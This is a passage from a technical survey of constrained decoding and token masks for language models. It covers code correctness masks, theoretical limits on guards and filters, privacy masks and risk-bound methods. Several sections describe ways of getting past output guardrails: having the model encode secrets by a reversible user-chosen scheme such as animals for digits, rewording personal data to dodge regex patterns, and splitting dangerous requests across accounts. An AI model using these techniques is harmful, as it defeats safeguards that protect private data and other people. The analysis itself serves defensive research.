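The zeros exaggerate the mask's benefit, though, because a model does worse when it fills isolated gaps than when it writes freely. On a set of 30 SQL tasks, Qwen3-0.6B got 76% of the queries right with no mask and 100% with the name mask. In a separate test with 60 samples, listing the legal columns in the prompt gave 93.3%, retrying failed queries up to four times gave 90.0%, and the mask gave 100%. In the SQL grammar that Zhang and colleagues print, the table name is already filled in and the model chooses only the column, which probably explains part of the mask's lead.

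Retrying also depends on an error message. Zhang and colleagues observed 11 types of error in CMake, a tool for building software, and 8 of them produced no message. A misspelled variable, for example, silently becomes an empty string. A mask prevents such errors even when the tool would not report them.

Without a mask, the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the wrong language's forms in all eight of its first TileLang samples. With the name grammars, it wrote 20 programs without a ghost reference, and 19 of them computed the right numbers. The other compiled but needed more shared memory than was available.

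The symbol-table step reduced throughput by 10.6% to 17.8% compared with XGrammar alone. Compared with no mask, the reduction averaged 17.3%, ranging from 10.7% to 12.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 18.2% to 29.9% for Qwen3-0.6B.

The mask doesn't make the model choose the right name. In a test on a more complex GPU program, all 8 of Qwen3-0.6B's outputs compiled, but only 5 gave correct numbers. The mask also doesn't make a run finish. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to completed outputs and don't count the runs that stopped at a token limit.

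They also describe which properties their method covers:

| Property | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Every reference is to a declared name | Yes |
| The name is of the required kind, such as a buffer | Yes |
| Its declaration is in an earlier region | Yes |
| A buffer has the required shape | Yes, if shapes never change after declaration |
| The program computes the right values | No |
| The program halts | No |
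| Facts that can change, such as whether a variable has been initialised | No |

The shape rule prevents errors that the model makes in practice. When the mask checked kind but not shape, Qwen3-0.6B picked a buffer of the wrong shape in 4 of 160 choices (2.5%). Adding shape to the lookup made this error impossible.

Zhang and colleagues present this as the boundary of what masks can enforce, but the last row is a limit only of their symbol table, whose entries never change within a block. In a program without branches or loops, a decoder can work out from the text whether each variable has been initialised, so a mask could enforce that rule. With branches, it has to consider every path through the program, as *AGDecode* does for C.

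### Type-correct code

A type checker can't just run on the unfinished text, because more text may still give an expression the right type. Suppose a TypeScript function must return a number, and the text so far ends in `return name`, where `name` is a string. Ending the statement there would be a type error, but `return name.length` is correct. So the decoder has to check whether an expression that starts with `name` can still become a number.

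*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, by Mündler and colleagues, treats this as a search through types. The search starts from the type of the expression so far and considers possible next steps, such as reading a field, calling a function or applying an operator. Each step leads to another type. The prefix is viable if some chain of steps reaches the required type, as reading `length` does in the example. If the model hasn't started the expression yet, the prefix is viable if some expression of the required type can be built from the names in scope. For a number, the literal `0` is enough.

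The search may never end on its own, because types can be nested without limit, as in lists of numbers, lists of lists of numbers, and functions that return such lists. *ChopChop* notes that no algorithm can decide viability exactly for type safety. Mündler and colleagues accept a mask that blocks some well-typed programs, while *ChopChop* uses one that keeps every well-typed program in the part of TypeScript it covers but also allows some prefixes that can't be completed.

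*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* combines many small grammars. When generation reaches a new construct, the decoder selects the grammar for it and fills in the names and types available at that point. This resembles the symbol-table method, but the designer must decide in advance which grammar belongs to which construct.

In all these systems, a well-typed program can still return the wrong answer or run forever.

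### Checking the set of possible programs

Mündler and colleagues designed their checker only for types, but *ChopChop* is a general framework. A developer supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove unwanted programs from a set.

As an illustration, suppose the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. The next token can't be `+`, because that would fix 2 as one of the numbers. It can be another `2`, because `1+221` is a valid answer. *ChopChop* reaches this result in three steps:

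1. It builds a description of every program that could begin with the text so far. For `1+2` it must allow for two cases, that the number 2 is finished and that more digits follow.
2. The pruners remove the programs that contain an even number or have an odd total.
3. The decoder checks whether any program is left. If none is, it discards the last token and draws another.

The set of possible programs is usually infinite, so a finite description of it has to refer to itself. For instance, "a sum is a number, or a sum followed by `+` and a number" describes all sums. The check in step 3 then works like the search for productive symbols in a grammar.

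The first application is refactoring, where the model must rewrite a program in a small language of arithmetic and function calls without changing what it computes. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. *ChopChop* therefore enforces a stricter condition, that a fixed list of rewrite rules, such as $x + y = y + x$, turns one program into the other. The decoder applies the rules to the original program up to a set limit and stores the results in a compact structure called an e-graph. An algorithm can decide whether a partial text can still become one of the stored programs.

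This is restrictive enforcement because it excludes programs that are equivalent for reasons the rules don't capture. The loss appears small here. Among 600 programs generated without this constraint, a manual check found 8 that could count as equivalent even though the rules didn't prove it.

The stricter equivalence check would have prevented two of CodeLlama-7B's outputs under an ordinary grammar mask. In one, the model wrote an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version", which parses because function calls in the language are written as words in a row. In the other, it was refactoring `start + (end - start) * scale` and stopped before adding the final `+ start`. The decoder would have withheld the end token at that point, and the model could still have added the missing term.

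The second application is type safety for a subset of TypeScript. The experiments tested three small models from 2023 on 10 refactoring tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures. Each run had a limit of 150 seconds. The table gives total successes across all temperatures, out of 50 for refactoring and 360 for TypeScript. The refactoring results are for the version of the prompt that asks the model to put its code between markers.

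| Decoder | Refactoring: DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B | TypeScript: DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0 | 13 | 13 | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 1 | 23 | 15 | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop | 45 | 41 | 38 | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues | – | – | – | 337 | 351 | 347 |

For TypeScript, a program only has to compile to count as a success. The grammar-only mask did worse than no mask, probably because its grammar covers a small part of the language and blocks many programs that would have compiled. The tool by Mündler and colleagues supports a larger part of the language, and *ChopChop* attributes that tool's lead to this.

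### Counting the runs that did not finish

*ChopChop* counts timeouts as failures but doesn't list them separately. For refactoring, however, the decoder returns a program only after checking that it is equivalent to the original, so every failed run must have ended without an output. Over both versions of the prompt, 242 of 300 runs succeeded and 58 (19%) failed. Those 58 runs satisfy partial correctness but not the liveness requirement.

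With *ChopChop*, 148 of 1,080 TypeScript runs (14%) failed. Most of these were probably unfinished too, although some may have failed because *ChopChop*'s type checker disagreed with the real compiler. Of the failures, 87 occurred at the highest temperature, 1.0.

*ChopChop* describes how a run gets stuck. In one program from the grammar-only test, CodeLlama-7B declared `divisors` as a constant and then wrote an assignment reducing it inside a loop. A type-checking mask would allow the declaration, which is legal, but block the assignment. The text is still viable, but the mask rules out the program the model was writing. In such cases the model typically continues with white space or comments. Sometimes it writes deeply nested arithmetic, which slows the checker until the run times out.

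The check added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the task, model and temperature. Without a mask, CodeLlama-13B takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token. With the check adding about 130 milliseconds per token in TypeScript, this model can produce roughly 700 tokens within the time limit. That should be enough for these short functions, so slow checking alone probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

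### Constraint solvers for C programs

*AGDecode* enforces three rules for C programs: no division by zero, no use of a null pointer (one that points to nothing), and no use of an uninitialised variable. As noted earlier, these are properties of the generated program's executions, but a violation can become certain while the model is still writing. Suppose the text so far is:

`void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

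The call to `malloc` returns a null pointer if no memory is available, and a caller may pass 0 for `num`. No continuation can prevent either error, so the prefix is bad. The model should have generated checks for both values first.

To find such errors, the decoder has to check every path that the program's execution might take. *AGDecode* uses Z3 for this, a solver that searches for solutions to logical formulas. The developer writes rules that attach information to each part of the program, such as which variables have values and which conditions hold. The unwritten parts become unknowns, and Z3 has to determine whether they can be filled in so that no execution breaks a rule.

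No solver can decide every query of this kind, so the decoder needs a policy for when Z3 returns no answer. It can reject the token, which keeps the guarantee but may block correct programs, or accept the token and leave the question to a later check, which may not resolve it either. The experiments used the second policy, with a limit of five seconds per query.

They gave CodeLlama-13B 77 tasks at three temperatures. The table adds up the solver's answers over all three.

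| Solver's answer | Queries | Share | What the decoder did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid completion exists | 5,051 | 43% | Rejected the token |
| A valid completion exists | 3,996 | 34% | Accepted the token |
| No answer within 5 seconds | 2,757 | 23% | Accepted the token |

So 41% of the tokens that the decoder accepted after a query were unverified when it accepted them. The solver usually rejected a token in one or two milliseconds, but its median time to confirm one was between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds. Including timeouts, each accepted token took roughly 3 seconds, or about 10 minutes for a 200-token function.

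Most timeouts occurred in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, for example, the `i` could be a complete index or the start of a longer name or expression, and the solver has to consider every possibility. Once the statement is complete, the same check is often simple. *AGDecode* therefore suggests checking at the ends of statements, which requires the decoder to back up when a check fails. The current version can't back up, so if it accepts a token that makes the program unsafe, a later query may reject every continuation and leave the run at a dead end.

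How easily the model recovers from a rejection also depends on the syntax. If the mask blocks `arr[` because `arr` may be null, the model can write `arr == NULL` instead, which adds the missing test. But C programs can also read a pointer's target by putting a star in front, as in `*arr`. Once the model has written the star, it needs a pointer known not to be null, and *AGDecode* reports that almost all such runs were bound to fail.

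*AGDecode* doesn't report how many programs were finished or fully verified, so the decoder's success rate is unknown. The query counts suggest it may have been low. At each temperature, the decoder accepted only about 26 to 34 tokens per task after a query. If it queried the solver for every token, most outputs were too short to be complete functions.

A fully verified program is guaranteed to satisfy only the three rules as the developer wrote them. *AGDecode* does not model the computer's memory, so a verified program can still read past the end of an array.

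A developer who wants a firm guarantee could accept unverified tokens while the program is unfinished and withhold the end token until the solver verifies the whole text. Each query covers everything written so far, so one successful query at the end would be enough.

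## Why most requirements on content cannot be enforced by masking

Masks for names, types and program equivalence work because a program can check the rule, or a stricter version of it. Developers also want outputs to be true, relevant and harmless. A short argument seems to show that no mask can enforce these requirements:

1. A token mask can enforce only safety properties.
2. Truth, relevance and harmlessness are not safety properties.
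3. So no token mask can enforce them.

Premise 1 holds only for exact enforcement, because a mask that permits only one canned answer never produces a false or dangerous one. The strongest possible conclusion is therefore that no mask enforces these requirements exactly.

The rule "if the run ends, its text is true" is a safety property, as is any rule of this form, so Premise 2 is wrong as stated. The same applies to the matching rules for harmless texts and relevant answers, once someone has defined those sets. Premise 2 would be right if the requirement also included that the run must end, because there are infinitely many true texts. But the same is true of a requirement that the run must end in valid JSON, and masks are useful for JSON.

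To enforce rules of this form, the decoder only needs a program that can check finished texts, and it withholds the end token until a text passes. The distinction between safety and liveness is therefore not enough to determine whether a mask can enforce truth or harmlessness. That depends on whether such a program exists and whether it returns a result early enough to be useful.

### Facts and intentions outside the text

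Suppose a hotel's assistant writes, "The pool is open until nine." This is true on Monday, but on Tuesday the pool is closed for repairs and the assistant gives the same answer to the same question. A checker that sees only the question and the answer must return the same verdict on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. A more powerful checker would do no better, because its input doesn't include whether the pool is open that day.

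Harm can depend on intentions in the same way. Instructions for opening a lock without a key help both a locked-out tenant and a burglar, and the two can send exactly the same request. No function of the request and the answer can approve one case and reject the other. A developer can decide to treat both alike, but that replaces a requirement about harm with a rule about texts.

A mask can enforce some factual requirements if the developer supplies the facts. If the hotel keeps its opening hours in a database, a mask can permit only the closing time stored there, just as a name mask permits only the columns that exist. The requirement is now "the stated time matches the database", which a program can check. This works for any claim that has a fixed place in the text and a trusted record, but not for claims that nobody has recorded. If the record is out of date, the mask forces the model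 to state the wrong time.

Intentions are harder to supply, because a user can lie about them. A service could offer lock-opening instructions only to locksmiths whose licence it has verified, but the verification would then enforce the restriction, which the mask can't do.

### What a generated program does

Some requirements depend only on the text and still have no checker. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

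The same reasoning applies to a program's effects on its surroundings. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it ever deletes a file. Given a program $P$ that contains no delete command, we can build a program $Q$ that runs $P$ and then deletes a file. $Q$ deletes a file exactly when $P$ halts, so such a checker could be used to decide whether $P$ halts, which no algorithm can do for every such $P$.

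*LLM Censorship* (2023) uses Rice's theorem to show that no filter can reliably recognise malware in every program a model might write. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more precise result for a guard, a program that sees a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or passes it. The paper assumes that the model can produce any string in response to some prompt. A guard that never passes a forbidden output or blocks a permitted one exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every guard makes infinitely many errors, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If a guard made only finitely many errors, they could be listed and corrected, and the corrected guard would decide the policy.

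The same argument applies to masks. The finished outputs of a computable mask form a decidable set, because a program can check each output's tokens against the mask. If the harmless programs do not form a decidable set, a mask that permits no harmful program must exclude infinitely many harmless ones. Looking further ahead or redrawing tokens doesn't change this. Randomness doesn't help either, since Amer and colleagues show that any guard that makes random choices errs on some output with probability at least one half.

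Truth has the same problem even in arithmetic, where it doesn't depend on outside facts. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing false ones. So a model that writes only true statements of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many of them, with or without a mask.

These theorems concern perfect guards, and Amer and colleagues stress that the theorems put no lower bound on a guard's average error. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many programs that no user ever asks for. *LLM Censorship* therefore doesn't show that a malware filter must fail often.

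The theorem also doesn't apply when there is a token limit, though this is little help in practice. With at most $N$ tokens there are finitely many outputs, so a table could in principle record whether each one meets the requirement. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the table would have about $10^{4505}$ entries, and someone would have to find the correct verdict for each.

A more practical answer is to change what the model may write. If the language has no delete command, no program in it can delete a file. Alternatively, the developer can require a formal proof that the program deletes nothing, and the decoder can withhold the end token until a proof checker accepts the proof. Both options exclude some harmless programs. Removing the command excludes programs that would use it only in a branch that never runs, and requiring a proof excludes programs for which the model doesn't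 find one.

The developer can also enforce the rule when the program runs, rather than when the model writes it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop a running program before every forbidden sequence of actions, without disturbing any permitted one, if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. A monitor can block a deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict it. Zhang and colleagues use masks to guarantee that names are declared, but leave the correctness of computed values to a verifier or monitor outside the mask.

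### When later text changes the verdict

Suppose the model writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." The sentence is false, but the next one may be "This is a popular myth." The text as a whole is then accurate. It is also more useful to someone who has heard the myth than a text that never mentions it.

If later text can always correct an earlier false statement, no unfinished text is a bad prefix, so an exact mask can never block an ordinary token. It can only block the end token until the text has corrected the error. A user who reads the answer as it appears may stop reading before the correction. If the run reaches its token limit before the error is corrected, the output will contain the false statement without the correction.

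A decoder can avoid this by blocking the false sentence before it is complete. But it then also blocks every text that quotes an error to correct it, including fact checks, many exam questions and much of the history of science. The developer has to choose whether to require accuracy of the finished text as a whole or of every partial text. If the output may be cut off anywhere, every partial text has to be accurate.

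A stricter format can reduce the conflict. Suppose every claim must follow a label, either `TRUE:` or `MYTH:`, and nothing later can change what a label means. The status of a claim is then settled before the model writes it, so a mask can block a false claim after `TRUE:` and allow the same words after `MYTH:`. The decoder can also protect the reader by holding back the output until the end token arrives. Both remedies work only if the decoder can check the claims.

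### One meaning, many wordings

Even when the forbidden information is known exactly, a model can express it in more ways than anyone can list. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2025) describes token masks meant to keep personal data out of the output. The decoder compares a window of recent text with regular expressions for email addresses, US Social Security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers, and blocks tokens that would extend a match. The mask avoids the delay of redacting finished text, which can come too late if the user reads the output as it streams.

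The test used synthetic personal data with 14 label types. Some prompts supplied the true beginning of an item, others reworded the context, and others asked for whole records. The paper reports that leakage fell substantially with competitive latency, and describes the privacy guarantee as provable.

A mask of this kind can guarantee only that no output matches its patterns. The number 123-45-6789 matches, but "one two three, forty-five, sixty-seven eighty-nine" does not, nor do the same digits in reverse order or with a word after each one. Adding patterns still leaves other wordings unblocked. The patterns also match harmless text. The software version 10.4.2.17 has the form of an IP address, and a pattern can't distinguish a private email address from a company's public help desk address. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) notes that regular expressions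 produce many false positives and do poorly on data without a fixed format.

A user who wants the data can also choose how the model words it. *LLM Censorship* describes an attack in which the user tells the model to transform its output by a rule the user can reverse. For example, the user could assign an animal to each digit and ask for the number as a list of animals. The list reveals the number only to someone who knows the assignment, and the user can invent a new assignment for every request. A token limit doesn't prevent this. Amer and colleagues point out that what has to stay hidden depends on what the recipient can decode, so no fixed set of strings describes it.

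A learned detector can replace the patterns and recognise wordings that nobody listed. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares rule-based, lexical, entity-recognition and language-model detectors on 11 types of personal data in the reasoning that models write before answering. In one set of results, detection caught 1,086 of 1,090 items in text from Llama 3.3 but only 516 of 847 in text from DeepSeek-R1, where it missed all 50 Social Security numbers. Because a detector can miss items, a mask built on it guarantees only that the detector flagged nothing in the output.

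### Requirements on several outputs

A mask that keeps a secret out of the text can still reveal it. Suppose a customer's phone number is 5550137, and the mask bans exactly this string. A user asks the model to list all numbers from 5550100 to 5550199, and only 5550137 is missing from the list. The user learns the number from the gap, even though the output doesn't contain it.

The ban fails here because the output depends on the secret. In security research, non-interference is the stronger requirement that what an observer sees must not depend on the secret. Testing it means comparing what the system writes for one phone number with what it would write for another. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for such conditions, which apply to the whole set of runs a system can produce and not to each run by itself.

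Equal treatment is another example. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans and write the letters, and two applicants differ only in their names. The bank may approve both or refuse both, but it must not approve one and refuse the other. A mask that works on each letter separately can't prevent unequal decisions if it permits both approval and refusal for each applicant. To guarantee equal treatment, it would have to permit only one decision, the same for both applicants, which would leave the model to choose only the wording of the letters.

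The decoder can avoid this by generating the two letters in a single run. "The two decisions agree" is then an ordinary safety property, because once the first letter approves the loan, the mask can block a refusal in the second. If there is only one real applicant, the bank can generate a second letter for the same finances under another name and discard it. This roughly doubles the computation and tests agreement only for the names the bank tries.

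A simpler way to guarantee non-interference is to keep the secret out of both the prompt and the mask. If neither depends on the applicant's name, and the model receives no other information about the name, the output can't depend on it either. This guarantee is exact and doesn't require constraining any tokens. However, removing the name doesn't remove indirect clues, such as a postcode from which the model can guess the applicant's background.

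Several harmless outputs can also add up to a harmful one. A user may ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure in separate questions, none of which looks suspicious. Amer and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis. A checker that reads the whole conversation can treat it as one long run, but not if the user spreads the questions over several unconnected accounts.

### Bounding the risk of a proxy violation

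When developers can't check the property they care about, they usually check a proxy. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a model is to violate such a proxy on a given prompt, but doesn't constrain the model. The calculation requires the model's full token probabilities.

The developer supplies a predicate $\varphi$, a test that a program can apply to any sequence of tokens. An output satisfies the property $\mathbf{G}\varphi$, read "always $\varphi$", if $\varphi$ holds for every prefix of the output. Any such property is prefix-closed.

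The quantity of interest is $P$, the probability that the model produces a complete output that satisfies $\mathbf{G}\varphi$. There are too many outputs to add up, so BEAVER computes two bounds on $P$. It starts from the empty text and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the most probable unfinished text found so far.
2. Ask the model for the probabilities of its next tokens.
3. Discard every continuation that violates $\varphi$ and keep the rest.

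The lower bound is the total probability of the finished outputs it has kept. The upper bound adds the probability of the unfinished texts. Suppose, for example, that the first token is `A` with probability 0.6, `B` with 0.3 and `C` with 0.1, and that `C` violates the rule. The upper bound drops to 0.9. If the model then ends after `A` half the time and otherwise writes something that violates the rule, the finished output `A` has probability 0.3 and the unfinished `B` has 0.3. $P$ therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so at least 40% of outputs violate the rule.

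BEAVER relies on $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ being a safety property. If a prefix violates it, every continuation does too, so BEAVER can count the prefix's whole probability as a violation without exploring further.

Some requirements can only be checked on complete text. For these, $\varphi$ accepts every prefix that could still meet the requirement and tests the text when a completion marker appears, much as a mask can withhold the end token. Suresh and colleagues use this on school mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. If a grove has `t` trees before planting and `tf` afterwards, the number planted is `tf - t`. Correctness can be checked here because the benchmark supplies the correct formula, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to it. The probability that Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly was between 43.5% and 45.4%.

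The main experiments covered four proxies and 12 open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts on which BEAVER proved that at least 10% of a model's outputs violate the proxy.

| Intended property | What violates the proxy | Prompts | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private data | An email address from a known leaked set | 100 | 9% | 69% |
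| Secure code | A match with a known insecure pattern | 204 | 5% | 57% |
| No stereotyping | A classifier detects agreement with a stereotype | 320 | 0% | 82% |
| No toxic language | A toxicity classifier gives a score above 0.5 | 318 | 0% | 65% |

For all but the privacy task, the prompts included instructions meant to provoke violations, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Outputs were also short, at most 16 to 48 tokens. BEAVER used up to 100 model calls per prompt. In a comparison on six of the models, it identified 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts on the last three tasks as a method that draws complete outputs at random, even though that method had ten times as many calls. On the privacy task, where outputs were very short, the two were about equal.

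A high percentage in the table proves that there is risk, but a low one may only mean that the calculation stopped before it found the violations. Suresh and colleagues make this point about Llama-3.2-3B, which looked safest overall but used nearly all its calls on every task. The same caution applies to the two Phi-4 models, which scored 0% on stereotyping and toxicity but averaged 99 calls on each. Qwen3-4B also scored 0% on stereotyping, but it averaged 47.5 calls, so its bounds had closed on many prompts.

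The bounds are valid for the proxies. How much they reveal about the intended properties depends on how well the two match:

- **Privacy.** If the leaked set contains `karnold@enron.com`, the proxy doesn't cover "karnold at enron dot com".
- **Secure code.** One flagged pattern puts a variable directly into a database query, which can let an attacker insert commands. If the variable can only hold a whole number, there is no such danger.
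- **Toxicity.** A text may quote an insult and then condemn it. If the classifier's score passes 0.5 after the insult, the output counts as toxic even if the finished text would score lower.

In the toxicity case, a violation is permanent because of how $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ is defined, not because readers would judge the finished text toxic.

### Masking by an estimate of safety

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, build a mask from predictions. They define the value of a partial text as the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, will produce a safe output. The decoder allows a token only if the resulting text has a value of at least $c$, a threshold the developer sets. An ordinary mask, by contrast, allows a token whenever a good continuation exists, however unlikely the model is to write it.

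If the decoder knew the true values, the mask would work perfectly. This follows from the definition in two steps:

1. *There are no dead ends.* The value of a text is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the text has a value of at least $c$, at least one next token must also lead to a value of at least $c$.
2. *Every finished output is safe.* After the end token nothing is left to chance, so the value is 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it isn't. Any positive threshold therefore blocks the end token after an unsafe text.

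The argument requires only a first token that reaches the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues state a weaker guarantee, that the chance of a safe output never falls below $c$.

Their main theorem limits unnecessary interventions. The beginning of a safe output may look dangerous, as when a text quotes a threat in order to explain how to report it, and the mask may then block a token that would have led to a safe ending. If the unmasked model answers a given prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of its safe outputs that the mask would disturb is at most

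$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, this is about 1% at a threshold of 0.1, 11% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.8. The proof treats the odds that an output will turn out unsafe as a player's fortune in a fair game, where a player who starts with one coin has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten.

The true values are unknown in practice, so a small network estimates them from the model's internal state. The network is trained on outputs that another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, has labelled safe or unsafe. Because the theorem may not hold for estimates, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of outputs labelled safe. This keeps the probability of disturbing a safe output at or below a level the developer chooses, for new prompts drawn from the same source.

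This guarantee covers false alarms but doesn't limit how many unsafe outputs get through. Step 2 above no longer applies, because even after the end token the estimate is only a prediction. The decoder can also choose a token below the threshold. It draws a fixed number of candidate tokens, and if all of them are below the threshold, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

In experiments with Mistral 7B, a small model, value-filtered decoding offered a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than three other steering methods. It did about as well as the others on outputs that would have been unsafe without intervention, and its advantage came from leaving safe outputs alone. The Llama model that labelled the training data also scored the results, so the evaluation can't detect that model's consistent mistakes.

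### How a mask changes a detector's error rate

A mask built on a detector of harmful text can miss a larger share of that text than the detector missed in testing, because the mask steers the model away from the texts that the detector recognises.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of these and nothing else. If the application deletes the flagged outputs, 10 harmful ones remain among 910, or about 1%. A mask instead makes the model continue those 90 outputs differently, which may express the same harmful content in words the detector doesn't recognise. If this happens in 40 of the 90 cases, 50 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, or 5%, and the detector flags none of them.

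To find the real error rate, someone has to judge outputs written under the mask by some means other than the mask, such as having people read a random sample. If they read 300 outputs and find nothing harmful, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of this size would contain no harmful outputs only about one time in twenty. This is a statistical guarantee about the intended property, but it holds only for the kind of prompts in the sample and only as far as the readers can recognise harm.
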